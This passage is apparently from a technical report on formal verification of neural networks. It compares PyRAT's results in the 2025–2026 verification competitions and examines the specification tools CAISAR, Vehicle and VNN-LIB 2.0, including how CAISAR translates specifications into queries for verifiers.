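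PyRAT also came third in the extended track in 2026, with 478 points out of 600. Four of the track's six benchmarks required the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which allows properties that relate several networks or inputs. PyRAT solved 139 of the 150 instances on three of these four benchmarks and none of the 50 on the fourth. On one set of ACAS Xu problems, it solved 40 of 50, compared with 38 for Vibecheck.

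### Where PyRAT gains and loses

In both years α,β-CROWN solved about 480 more regular-track instances than PyRAT. PyRAT finds most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN finds, but it proves many fewer true properties, which account for more than 80% of the gap. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved in 2026 on twelve benchmarks, ordered roughly by number of inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Instances | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
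|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| LSNC (stability of a controller) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 1,080 |
| NN4Sys | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 163 | 194 |
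| Collins RUL | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 119 | 160 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 70 | 123 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 110 | 177 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 15 | 18 |

On networks with five inputs or fewer, where splitting the inputs works well, PyRAT solved as many instances as the winner or one fewer. On CIFAR-100, the vision transformers and TinyImageNet, it solved between 57% and 74% as many as α,β-CROWN. The CIFAR-100 gap was almost entirely in proofs. PyRAT proved 88 properties and α,β-CROWN 127, while they found 31 and 33 counterexamples respectively. The GPU did not close this gap, as α,β-CROWN solved 43 more instances than PyRAT in 2025 and 41 more in 2026.

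The result was similar on a new image benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, whose networks had been specially trained to be robust. PyRAT solved 16 of the 60 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 38. The comparison slightly favours α,β-CROWN, because Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, chose the instances by how long α,β-CROWN needed for them. α,β-CROWN had already settled seven in ten of them within 1,000 seconds, and he chose none for being feasible for PyRAT.

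PyRAT's largest loss in 2026 was on LSNC, where the task is to show that a small neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties, although these problems have only 6 inputs, so the number of inputs does not fully explain its results. It may have been hurt by the time limit, which averaged less than half a minute, or by the set of states to check, which is a ring-shaped region instead of a box. α,β-CROWN's developers had worked specifically on this kind of problem, and they also proposed the benchmark.

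PyRAT also did badly on traffic-sign networks, finding 1 counterexample while α,β-CROWN found 36. No tool proved any property of these networks. They use the sign function, which is flat except at a single jump, so gradient-based attacks have no slope to follow.

### Counterexamples and errors

The organisers do not know the correct answer to most instances. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. The organisers run the network on the input that tool returned, using ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and check whether the output violates the property. If it does, any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points.

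In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore published two sets of results. In the official set, a counterexample had to violate the property on the organisers' machine. The alternative set also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of violating it.

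PyRAT had no errors in the official results, while SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2. In the alternative results, which used a less strict check, PyRAT had two errors, both on MetaRoom, a set of image classifiers tested against tiny camera movements. PyRAT claimed proofs of 97 of MetaRoom's 100 properties, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each claimed counterexamples to 5, so at least two properties received both answers. Either PyRAT's proofs were wrong or the properties held by so little that rounding produced an apparent violation. It is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

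Contradictory answers from two tools could also distort the scores of other tools. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 properties received both answers. Under the official scoring, both tools received credit, NNV ranked first on the benchmark and PyRAT scored 45.3 points. The alternative scoring penalised NNV for 19 errors, and PyRAT's score rose to 66.7. Overall, PyRAT lost only ten points under the alternative scoring, because this gain offset most of its penalty on MetaRoom.

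The 2026 rules try to prevent such conflicts in three ways:

- The returned input must lie exactly within the permitted set, with no tolerance.
- The organisers compute the output with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and the related software, always on a CPU.
- A counterexample that violates the property outright earns points and can prove another tool wrong. One that misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot be used against anyone.

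Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the reference program also rounds its results. Two tools that give opposite answers on a borderline instance can still both earn points, but a tool no longer loses 150 points because another tool reported a doubtful counterexample.

Under these rules, PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors in 2026, and the other eight tools each had at least one. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes at least some of them to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

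A wrong proof that no other tool refutes still earns 10 points. Wrong proofs are especially hard to refute on the vision-transformer benchmark, because its proposers removed the images for which they could find an attack. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score. ACT's result also reduced PyRAT's score on that benchmark from about 57 to 35.

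Benchmarks with known answers offer better evidence. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random logic puzzles as networks, half of them with a solution and half without. In 2026 PyRAT found all 50 solutions and proved that 39 of the other 50 puzzles had none. It made no errors, while SuperSimple made 14 errors. On that year's version of SoundnessBench, PyRAT proved 14 properties and found 7 counterexamples, again with no errors, while NeuralSAT made 8 errors and α,β-CROWN made one. These results suggest that PyRAT's abstractions are reliable, though on a GPU it does not round its bounds outwards.

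### How large the networks are

The networks in the 2026 competition range from 275 parameters in LSNC to 138 million in VGGNet16. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 properties, so a network's size alone does not prevent PyRAT from verifying it. But some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, and so cover a far smaller set of inputs than those that allow all 150,528 input values to change.

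A network can also be simpler than its parameter count suggests. The largest two-level lattice network has 67 million parameters, but most are zeros, because its designer used ordinary fully connected layers to represent a structure with many separate paths.

The competition includes modern architectures only in reduced form. Its vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN's developers kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones would be too hard to verify, and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to analyse. PyRAT still proved only 70 of the 200 robustness properties.

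The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots, but the verifier checks a two-layer classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not a language model. A separate program first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier reads. A proof covers every point in a box around a sentence and its generated paraphrases. It doesn't show that other paraphrases fall inside the box.

### What a place in the ranking is worth

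Each team may choose different settings for its tool on each benchmark. PyRAT's developers say they select verification modes and abstract domains this way. Teams must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, but they can study the benchmarks beforehand. An engineer with a new network has no such settings to start from and may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, which could make its scores a better guide to ordinary use. The organisers have listed reducing the amount of tuning among their aims for future competitions.

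The teams' votes on benchmarks also affect the ranking. Each team has an interest in voting for benchmarks that suit its tool, although a benchmark needs support from half of the teams to enter the regular track. Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed or helped to propose NN4Sys, the vision transformers, LSNC and SoundnessBench, and CORA's team proposed a benchmark named after its tool.

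The organisers also have ties to the competitors. Julien Girard-Satabin of CEA-List, one of CAISAR's developers, co-wrote the 2026 report, and CEA-List helped pay for the computing in 2025. But he is not listed on PyRAT's competition team, and several rivals have closer links to the organisers. Among the organisers, Bak built Vibecheck, Tobias Ladner works on CORA, ThanhVu Nguyen on NeuralSAT, and Taylor Johnson on NNV and n2v. The field is small, so there may be few qualified organisers without a tool of their own. Outsiders can partly check the outcome because the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they also released the software that runs the competition.

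Many of the instances are easy. Kaulen entered SuperSimple in 2026 as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, tries to prove the property with basic bounds, and gives up if both fail. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances (46%), and on the malware benchmark it solved 149 of 150, three more than PyRAT. A high total of solved instances is therefore less informative than success on the instances SuperSimple did not solve. On ACAS Xu, for example, SuperSimple solved 92 of 186 instances and PyRAT solved them all.

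## The properties that CAISAR can express

CEA-List designed CAISAR's language because VNN-LIB 1.0, the format verifiers share, suits little beyond local robustness and simple functional properties of a single network. CEA-List considers the usual benchmarks biased towards such problems and far from what industrial users need.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 covered

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file describes a counterexample to a property. Its variables are the network's inputs (X_0, X_1, ...) and outputs (Y_0, Y_1, ...). For property 1 of ACAS Xu, the file bounds the five inputs and requires Y_0 to be at least 3.991, which is a score of 1,500 after rescaling. The property is false if a verifier finds values that satisfy every constraint, and true if it proves that no such values exist.

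Alberti and colleagues summarise the properties that fit this format in one formula. For a network f and constants a, b, c and d, it reads

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i, then cⱼ ≤ f(x)ⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every output j, and f(x)ₚ ≤ f(x)ₖ for every k in K,

where p is one chosen output and K a set of others. Files in the competition can also join such conditions with "or". The files are long, because they bound each input separately. Local robustness at one CIFAR-100 image takes 6,144 bounds, two for each of its 3,072 colour values, and the next image needs a new file.

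The format provides no way to refer to a second network, apply one network to two inputs, or transform an input before it enters the network. Ladner and colleagues describe two cases in which benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output layer. In a benchmark on power grids, the property involves sines and cosines, so the designers built the formulas into the network.

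The usual workaround for verifying properties of several networks is to merge the networks into one ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the merged file is not what is deployed, and that a verifier can no longer share bounds between two copies of the same network. Both objections also apply to CAISAR, which merges networks before it calls a verifier.

### The embedding gap

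Many networks, like those for ACAS Xu, compute with rescaled numbers. The surrounding program converts measurements with a function e, runs the network f, and converts the result back with a function u. The engineers' requirement concerns u(f(e(x))), but a verifier usually receives only f. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about f with proofs about u(f(e(x))).

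Their example is a small network that steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. Let p be the current sensor reading, q the previous one, and v the change in velocity that the network recommends. Daggitt and colleagues proved, in the proof assistant Agda, that the car stays on the road if

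|v + 2p − q| < 1.25 whenever |p| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25.

The network does not read p and q, however, but x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and x₁ = (q + 4)/8. In these units, both inputs range over [0.09375, 0.90625] and the requirement becomes

2.75 < v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

A verifier needs this second version, but an engineer would struggle to recognise it as the condition for staying on the road. If someone made a sign error while deriving it by hand, the verifier might prove the wrong property without anyone noticing.

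In CAISAR, the user writes the conversion into the specification. For ACAS Xu, Alberti and colleagues define one function that subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range, and another that converts the network's score s back to its original scale as 373.94992s + 7.51888. The requirement can then use the original threshold of 1,500, which corresponds to the 3.991 in the handwritten file. A wrong constant would still lead to a proof of the wrong property, but a reviewer can compare the constants with those in the deployed program.

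### WhyML and what CAISAR adds to it

WhyML already had functions, logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". It is strongly typed, so Why3 rejects a specification that, for example, compares a model with a number. CAISAR adds operations for machine learning:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `read_model` | Loads a model from a file |
| `m @@ v` | The output of model m on the input vector v |
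| `v[i]` | Element i of vector v |
| `has_length v n` | True if v has n elements |
| `mapi` | Applies a function to each element of a vector |
| `read_dataset` | Loads labelled examples from a CSV file |
| `forall_` | Requires a condition for every element of a vector or dataset |

CAISAR treats a model as a function with no side effects, so the expression `m @@ v` can be used wherever a vector can, including as the input to another model. The model can also be a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples.

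### Two specifications in plain words

One of the examples that Alberti and colleagues give concerns two networks in sequence. In plain words, it reads:

1. Load the networks nn1 and nn2 and a labelled dataset, and set ε to 0.01.
2. Take each example e in the dataset, with its correct label l.
3. Consider every vector e′ that has the same length as e, stays within the valid range of each feature, and differs from e by at most ε in each element.
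4. Run nn1 on e′, then run nn2 on the result.
5. For every valid label j other than l, the final score of l must be at least the score of j.

This property is close to local robustness, but it uses the dataset's label instead of the network's own answer. It therefore fails if the two networks misclassify the original example, even consistently. The text introducing the example applies the perturbation to the output of nn1, but the specification, which is more reliable here, applies it to the input.

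The other example compares two networks:

1. Load nn1 and nn2, and set δ to 0.125.
2. Consider every vector of five numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Run both networks on it.
4. The first output of nn1 minus the first output of nn2 must lie between −δ and δ.

A user could write this property for a compressed network and its original to bound the difference between their outputs. The example covers only the first output. For a classifier, the user would have to bound every output, and the predicted class could still change wherever the original's two highest scores are within 2δ of each other. To guarantee the same class, the user would need to compare the two networks' rankings of the classes directly.

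Other properties compare the outputs of one network on two inputs. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a search should not give a lower estimate when the search is widened. Fairness requires that two applicants who differ only in a trait such as gender get the same decision. CAISAR can express these properties, but no verifier that Alberti and colleagues tried proved either of their two examples.

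### How the language grew

These features arrived over three and a half years, according to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025).

| Version | Date | Additions that matter for specifications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | July 2022 | First public release |
| 0.2 | June 2023 | Output in VNN-LIB, robustness checks over a dataset |
| 1.0 | December 2023 | Vectors, datasets and the application of models in WhyML |
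| 2.0 | June 2024 | Several networks in one property, vector addition, ACAS Xu example with explicit normalisation |
| 3.0 | January 2025 | More network operators for SMT solvers |
| 4.0 | June 2025 | Compressed (quantised) networks, vector subtraction |
| 5.0 | December 2025 | Global robustness over a whole input domain |

Support for VNN-LIB made it easier to connect new verifiers. According to CAISAR's announcement of version 0.2, adding a verifier that reads the format would require changing only two small files. Version 2.0 changed the language more, as it first allowed a property to involve more than one network. OCaml's package index has since listed a version 6.0 (*package caisar*).

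### Global robustness and confidence

Global robustness extends local robustness to every pair of inputs:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x′),

where class(x) is the network's answer on x. No useful classifier satisfies this on a connected set of inputs. Take one input that the network labels A and another that it labels B, and walk from one to the other in steps shorter than ε. Somewhere along the way the label must change, and the two points on either side of that step are a counterexample. Only a network that gives every input the same label can pass. In its tutorial on image classifiers, the manual of CAISAR checks local robustness around each element of a dataset instead of the global property, because the dataset is finite.

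Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, proposed a weaker requirement that a good classifier can meet. They take the highest probability that softmax assigns to a class as the network's confidence, conf(x), and choose a threshold κ. The network must satisfy

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

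The label may now change at a decision boundary, as long as the network's confidence is low on both sides. For fairness, the distance condition instead allows a sensitive attribute to differ and keeps the other attributes close.

To check such a property, Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network with twice as many inputs. They used Marabou, which cannot handle softmax directly, so they enclosed it between simpler functions. If zᵢ is the score of class i, m the highest score among the other n − 1 classes, and σ the sigmoid function, then

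σ(zᵢ − m − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ σ(zᵢ − m).

They then approximated σ by 35 straight segments. With two classes, log(n − 1) is zero and the two bounds are equal. With ten classes, the bounds can differ by 0.5, which is a large error for a probability.

The tested networks had at most 50 neurons and classified records about people. On a credit-risk network, Marabou found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. On three other networks, it proved robustness for every threshold above 0.5 in 50 seconds or less. The fairness results were more mixed. On a network trained on data about criminal defendants, changing a defendant's ethnicity could change the network's answer even when its confidence was above 0.99. Marabou took almost three hours to prove fairness for this network, and only for answers with a confidence above 0.999.

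A network can also satisfy the property trivially if its confidence never exceeds the threshold κ. A developer can cause this by dividing all of the network's scores by a large enough number, which lowers every confidence without changing any answer. A proof is therefore informative only if the network's confidence often exceeds κ in normal use and reflects how often the network is right.

In 2026, some of the same researchers argued that their definition could also be too strict, because it forbids a confident answer from changing into an unsure one. The symmetric version in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* requires equal answers only when the network is confident about both inputs. This makes sense if a person reviews the unsure cases. The paper also extends the proofs from 15 ReLUs to as many as 500 by tracking the difference between the two runs in a separate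 zonotope. These networks are still much smaller than those for which verifiers can prove local robustness.

CAISAR added confidence-based properties in version 5.0 (CAISAR, 2025). In an earlier internship notice, CEA had set out its plan to add the definitions of Athavale and colleagues.

### Properties that remain out of reach

WhyML can express more properties than CAISAR can pass on to a verifier. A user who writes "for every vector" must also fix the vector's length, because CAISAR replaces the vector with one variable per element. This is not a problem for a network with a fixed number of inputs, but it rules out properties that cover texts or recordings of every length.

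CAISAR also cannot directly handle properties that alternate "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every position of the car, there is a steering command that keeps it on the road". Verifiers search for one set of values that breaks a property. To break this one, they would have to find a position and then prove that every possible command fails there. If there are only five commands, the user can avoid the problem by listing them with "or".

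A richer specification language doesn't help with concepts that nobody can define, such as a pedestrian in an image. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Vehicle, which they say is not easily applicable to computer vision or natural language.

A generator network can partly solve this problem by supplying the definition. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A separate network then estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the original value. "An image of a vehicle 20 metres away" is thus defined as "an image that the generator produces for 20 metres". A proof covers every such image within the stated ranges, but it applies to camera images only to the extent that the generator reproduces them.

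### Vehicle

Vehicle, the tool that Daggitt and colleagues built for problems such as the steering example, has a specification language with similar aims. Its users also write properties in physical units and include the normalisation, and its type system catches vectors of the wrong size. It differs from CAISAR mainly in what it does with the specification. Vehicle translates it into three forms:

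- a loss function for training, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the property;
- queries for the verifier Marabou;
- a statement in Agda, which users can combine with a proof about the rest of the system.

The link to Agda allowed Daggitt and colleagues to prove that the car stays on the road, not only that its network satisfies a formula. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. The team has formally proved that the translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but has not done so for the Agda translation.

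Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap, though CAISAR's developers use the term somewhat differently. CAISAR converts between physical and rescaled units, and its ACAS Xu example has included this conversion explicitly since version 2.0. But CAISAR does not extend a proof about a network to the whole system, which is the larger problem Daggitt and colleagues mean. It also does not turn specifications into training objectives. Its advantage over Vehicle is its range of verifiers, since Vehicle users depend on Marabou alone. Alberti and colleagues argue that a specification language should work with many verifiers as well as be expressive.

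### VNN-LIB 2.0

The new version of VNN-LIB brings several of CAISAR's features into the common format. A file now begins by declaring one or more networks, with a name, a number type and a size for each input and output, and its constraints can refer to any of them. A user can compare two networks directly by declaring both, setting their inputs equal, and asking for outputs that differ by more than 0.125, for example. To put two networks in sequence, the user sets each input of one equal to the corresponding output of the other.

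A declaration can also state that two networks are the same file (`equal-to`) or have the same structure with different weights (`isomorphic-to`). Global robustness and monotonicity need `equal-to`, while `isomorphic-to` can be used to compare a network before and after retraining or compression. A verifier can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other, which it cannot easily do with a merged file. Constraints can also refer to values inside a network.

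Roy and colleagues also gave the format a precise grammar and meaning, and checked their consistency in Agda. Version 1.0 had neither, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. The number types address the rounding problem described in the section on PyRAT's guarantees. A user who declares a value as `float32` is asking about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Declaring it as `real` lets the verifier ignore the deployed network's rounding, and records that the proof may not hold for the running program.

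PyRAT's developers added support for the new format in 2026, including support for several inputs and networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers credit this to PyRAT's zonotopes, whose shared noise symbols can express relations between two networks as easily as between two values in one. All benchmarks in that year's regular track came in both versions of the format, and the organisers hope to use only the new one in 2027.

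Some of the old workarounds are now unnecessary. A LinearizeNN property can relate inputs to outputs without the extra connection. However, the power-grid benchmark still needs its formulas inside the network, because the new version offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Confidence-based properties require a softmax layer in the network file, since the format has no exponential function. Constraints still cannot contain quantifiers, so properties with alternating quantifiers remain impossible to express.

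CAISAR remains useful mainly because people can read and reuse its specifications. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no functions, loops or datasets, so a user who writes the ACAS Xu conversion (373.94992 times the output plus 7.51888) into a constraint has to repeat it wherever it applies. Specifying robustness at one CIFAR-100 image still takes thousands of bounds in VNN-LIB 2.0, while a few lines in CAISAR cover a whole dataset. CAISAR also accepts support vector machines and can send the same property to verifiers that read only the older VNN-LIB format.

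Roy and colleagues list CAISAR and Vehicle among the higher-level tools the format should serve, and they thank several CAISAR and PyRAT developers for suggestions. If CAISAR wrote its queries in the new format, it could keep networks separate instead of merging them. The release notes for CAISAR 5.0 do not mention the format.

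## How CAISAR translates a specification for the verifiers

A CAISAR specification can combine several models, rescale their inputs and cover a whole dataset, but most verifiers accept only one network and a list of constraints on its inputs and outputs. CAISAR handles this mainly by editing the network, turning the parts of the specification that the constraints cannot express into extra nodes in the model's graph.

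### From a specification to a query

CAISAR takes much of its machinery from Why3, which already had a generator of logical goals, a library of transformations for them and a configuration file for each prover. Property 1 of ACAS Xu shows how the pieces work together. Alberti and colleagues write it as a short program with a contract. The program normalises five inputs, runs the network, picks the score for "clear of conflict" and converts it back to its original scale. The contract requires the inputs to describe a distant and slow intruder, and promises a result of at most 1,500. CAISAR then proceeds as follows:

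1. Why3 turns the program and its contract into a goal: for every vector of five inputs that meets the requirements, the result is at most 1,500.
2. CAISAR interprets its own built-in operations. It loads the network, replaces the vector with five variables x₀ to x₄, and writes the normalisation as five expressions (xₖ − mₖ)/rₖ, with the mean mₖ and range rₖ filled in as numbers.
3. It moves these expressions and the output conversion into the network, which becomes an edited network N′. The goal shrinks to simple bounds: if x₀ ≥ 55,947.691, x₃ ≥ 1,145 and x₄ ≤ 60, then N′(x₀, …, x₄) ≤ 1,500.
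4. It adapts the goal to the chosen verifier. Marabou searches for counterexamples, so CAISAR negates the goal and asks for inputs that meet the three conditions and give an output above 1,500.
5. It writes the network and the constraints to files, starts the verifier and translates the answer. "Valid" means that the verifier proved the property, and "Invalid" that it reported a counterexample.

The second step requires the length of each vector. CAISAR can infer the length from the specification's other conditions, and since version 2.0 it prompts the user for the missing condition if it cannot, according to OCaml's release notes. Datasets are easier to handle because their contents are fixed. CAISAR reads the file once and checks the condition for each example in it.

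### Editing the network

CAISAR edits models in the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), a graph in which each node records an operation, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and the type of number it computes with. NIR covers a subset of ONNX's operators. CAISAR can convert support vector machines and networks stored in ONNX or the older NNet format into NIR. It can then write the result as an ONNX file or as formulas for SMT solvers. CAISAR handles gradient-boosted trees in a separate pipeline.

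Most edits need only three kinds of node. A Gather node picks one element from a vector, a Concat node joins elements into a vector, and arithmetic nodes add, subtract, multiply or divide. To apply a network, CAISAR inserts a copy of the network's whole graph.

Take the expression

nn2(nn1(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn1(x₀).

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express it, because it involves two networks, uses one of them twice and adds a constant to an input. CAISAR searches the formula from the outside inwards for terms it can convert, and builds a new network nn3 from this one:

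1. An input node holds the vector [x₀, x₁], and two Gather nodes extract its elements.
2. One copy of nn1 reads x₁, while an addition node computes x₁ + ε.
3. A Concat node joins these two results, and a copy of nn2 reads them.
4. A second copy of nn1 reads x₀.
5. A last addition node sums the outputs of nn2 and the second nn1.

The formula now contains only nn3([x₀, x₁]), so a verifier that has never handled two networks can analyse it.

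Merging can also make the bounds tighter. Suppose that nn1(t) = ReLU(t), nn2(a, b) = ReLU(a − b), ε = 0.1, and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of nn3 is then 1.9. Analysing the networks one after another and passing on only intervals gives [0, 1] for nn1(x₁) and [−0.9, 1.1] for x₁ + 0.1. The upper bound on nn1(x₁) − (x₁ + 0.1) is therefore 1.9, and adding nn1(x₀) raises it to 2.9. A zonotope passed through the merged network preserves the dependence of both terms on x₁, so its upper bound is exactly 1.9.

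To compare two networks, CAISAR feeds both the same input and subtracts their outputs inside the graph. The property then only has to state that each difference lies between −δ and δ.

According to the announcement of CAISAR 2.0, users could already write specifications involving several networks, but CAISAR could not translate them into queries. Version 2.0 made this possible "within particular patterns". Alberti and colleagues limited the edits to linear arithmetic and avoided rarer operators, because verifiers may not support those operators or may slow down on them.

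*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes writing a compiler from WhyML to VNN-LIB as straightforward. That seems right for constraints on a single network, but CAISAR needed a graph editor to handle constraints on several, and the editor arrived almost two years after the first release.

An error in this editor could make a verifier prove something about the wrong network. CAISAR can save the edited network, so a user can inspect its graph or run it next to the original on sample inputs. Formally proving that the edits preserve a network's meaning is harder because, as Roy and colleagues point out, ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define a semantics for a subset of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

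### Turning a support vector machine into a graph

The training examples that a support vector machine (SVM) compares with an input x are its support vectors. With more than two classes, an SVM usually holds a contest between every pair. For classes a and b it computes

Σⱼ cₐⱼ f(x · Sₐⱼ) − Σⱼ c_bⱼ f(x · S_bⱼ) + i,

where Sₐⱼ and S_bⱼ are the support vectors of the two classes, the numbers c are weights specific to this pair, and i is a constant. A positive result is a vote for a and a negative one a vote for b. The class with the most votes wins.

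The function f depends on the kernel, the SVM's measure of similarity. With a linear kernel, f leaves the product of the input and the support vector unchanged, and with a polynomial kernel, f raises it to a power. The radial basis function, another common kernel, uses the distance between the two vectors instead. CAISAR has been able to represent this kernel since version 5.0.

As a graph, the SVM looks much like a small neural network. The first part multiplies the input by all the support vectors at once and applies f. The second part multiplies the results by the weights, adds the constants and checks which sums are positive. The last part counts the votes. With ten classes, there are 45 contests, and each class gets between 0 and 9 votes.

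Because votes are whole numbers, ties are common. If class 1 beats class 2, class 2 beats class 3, and class 3 beats class 1, each has one vote. The robustness property that Alberti and colleagues check requires the original class to win alone, so a tie counts as a failure.

### The nine verifiers

CAISAR calls all its back-end tools "provers", although its manual admits that some do not directly provide a logical proof (CAISAR). Alberti and colleagues list nine:

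| Kind | Tools | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network verifiers | PyRAT | Abstract interpretation |
| | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound |
| | nnenum | Abstract interpretation with linear programming |
| | Marabou | SMT solving specialised for networks |
| SVM verifier | SAVer | Abstract interpretation |
| General SMT solvers | CVC5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | Logical search over the network written as formulas |
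| Testing tool | AIMOS | Metamorphic testing |

The general SMT solvers are unlikely to verify more than very small networks, given their poor results on ACAS Xu in 2017, but they let CAISAR handle logical formulas that the specialised tools reject.

AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software), which CEA-List developed in the Confiance.ai programme, transforms test inputs in a way that should have a known effect on the answer and counts how often the model responds as expected. For example, blurring a photograph should leave the answer unchanged. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used AIMOS on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, mirroring one input and checking whether the advisory was mirrored as it should be. The networks gave the expected answer in 89.7% of cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and in between 95.3% and 99.8% of cases for each of the other four previous advisories.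 These figures cover only the inputs that AIMOS tried and prove nothing about how the networks behave on others. But the test runs quickly on a model of any size, and each failure it finds is a specific example of the model responding unexpectedly.

The user chooses the verifier. CAISAR detects which verifiers are installed, and a configuration file holds alternative settings for each. Version 5.0 added a single option that trades precision against speed in every supported verifier. In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues hoped to spare users the choice of verifier. They also wanted verifiers to cooperate, for example by having one divide the inputs for another, and saw this cooperation as the main difference from DNNV. At the time, CAISAR offered a summary of which verifiers had succeeded and which had failed. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues still described automatic advice on choosing a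 verifier as work in progress.

### ACAS Xu in original units

Alberti and colleagues tested the translation by checking the ten ACAS Xu properties in two versions. The normalised version states each property in the rescaled values that the network uses. The other version uses feet, radians and feet per second, and CAISAR builds the conversion into the network. They checked each property on one network, with a limit of 120 seconds per run.

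The table shows the answers and the average time in seconds over three runs. A dash means a timeout. A few totals exceed 120 seconds, probably because CAISAR splits some properties into several queries. Maraboupy is Marabou's Python interface.

| Property | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, original units | maraboupy, normalised | maraboupy, original units | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, original units |
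|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true (4) | true (4) | true (6) | – | true (8) | true (10) |
| 2 | true (4) | true (4) | true (25) | – | true (18) | true (51) |
| 3 | true (4) | true (4) | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | true (4) | true (4) | true (36) | false (3) | true (25) | – |
| 5 | true (4) | true (5) | true (91) | false (5) | – | – |
| 6 | true (7) | crash | – | – | true (152) | – |
| 7 | false (4) | crash | – | – | – | – |
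| 8 | false (4) | false (4) | false (1,808) | – | – | – |
| 9 | true (5) | true (9) | true (216) | false (5) | true (58) | – |
| 10 | true (4) | true (5) | false (146) | false (125) | true (12) | – |

PyRAT settled six properties in normalised units but only two in original units. The other four timed out, and the time for property 10 rose from 12 seconds to more than 120. Alberti and colleagues call the overhead moderate and note that the editing did not change PyRAT's answers, which is true only if timeouts do not count as changed answers.

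Even the normalised results are weaker than PyRAT's usual performance. In its developers' tests, with a similar time limit, PyRAT left only one of 186 ACAS Xu problems undecided. The settings or the machine used in CAISAR's experiment may therefore explain some of the timeouts. According to *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the package of files for rerunning the experiments, PyRAT also used one configuration for the normalised properties and another for those in original units, so the edited network may not be the only cause of the slowdown.

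Nnenum hardly slowed down. It crashed on two properties because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files, and returned results for the other eight in 9 seconds or less.

### Why flattened inputs slow a verifier

The conversion itself only subtracts a constant from each input and divides by another, which intervals and zonotopes both handle without loss. It should not affect PyRAT's rule for splitting inputs either. Measuring distance in feet makes the input's range thousands of times wider and its influence per foot smaller by the same factor, so the rule gives the input the same score.

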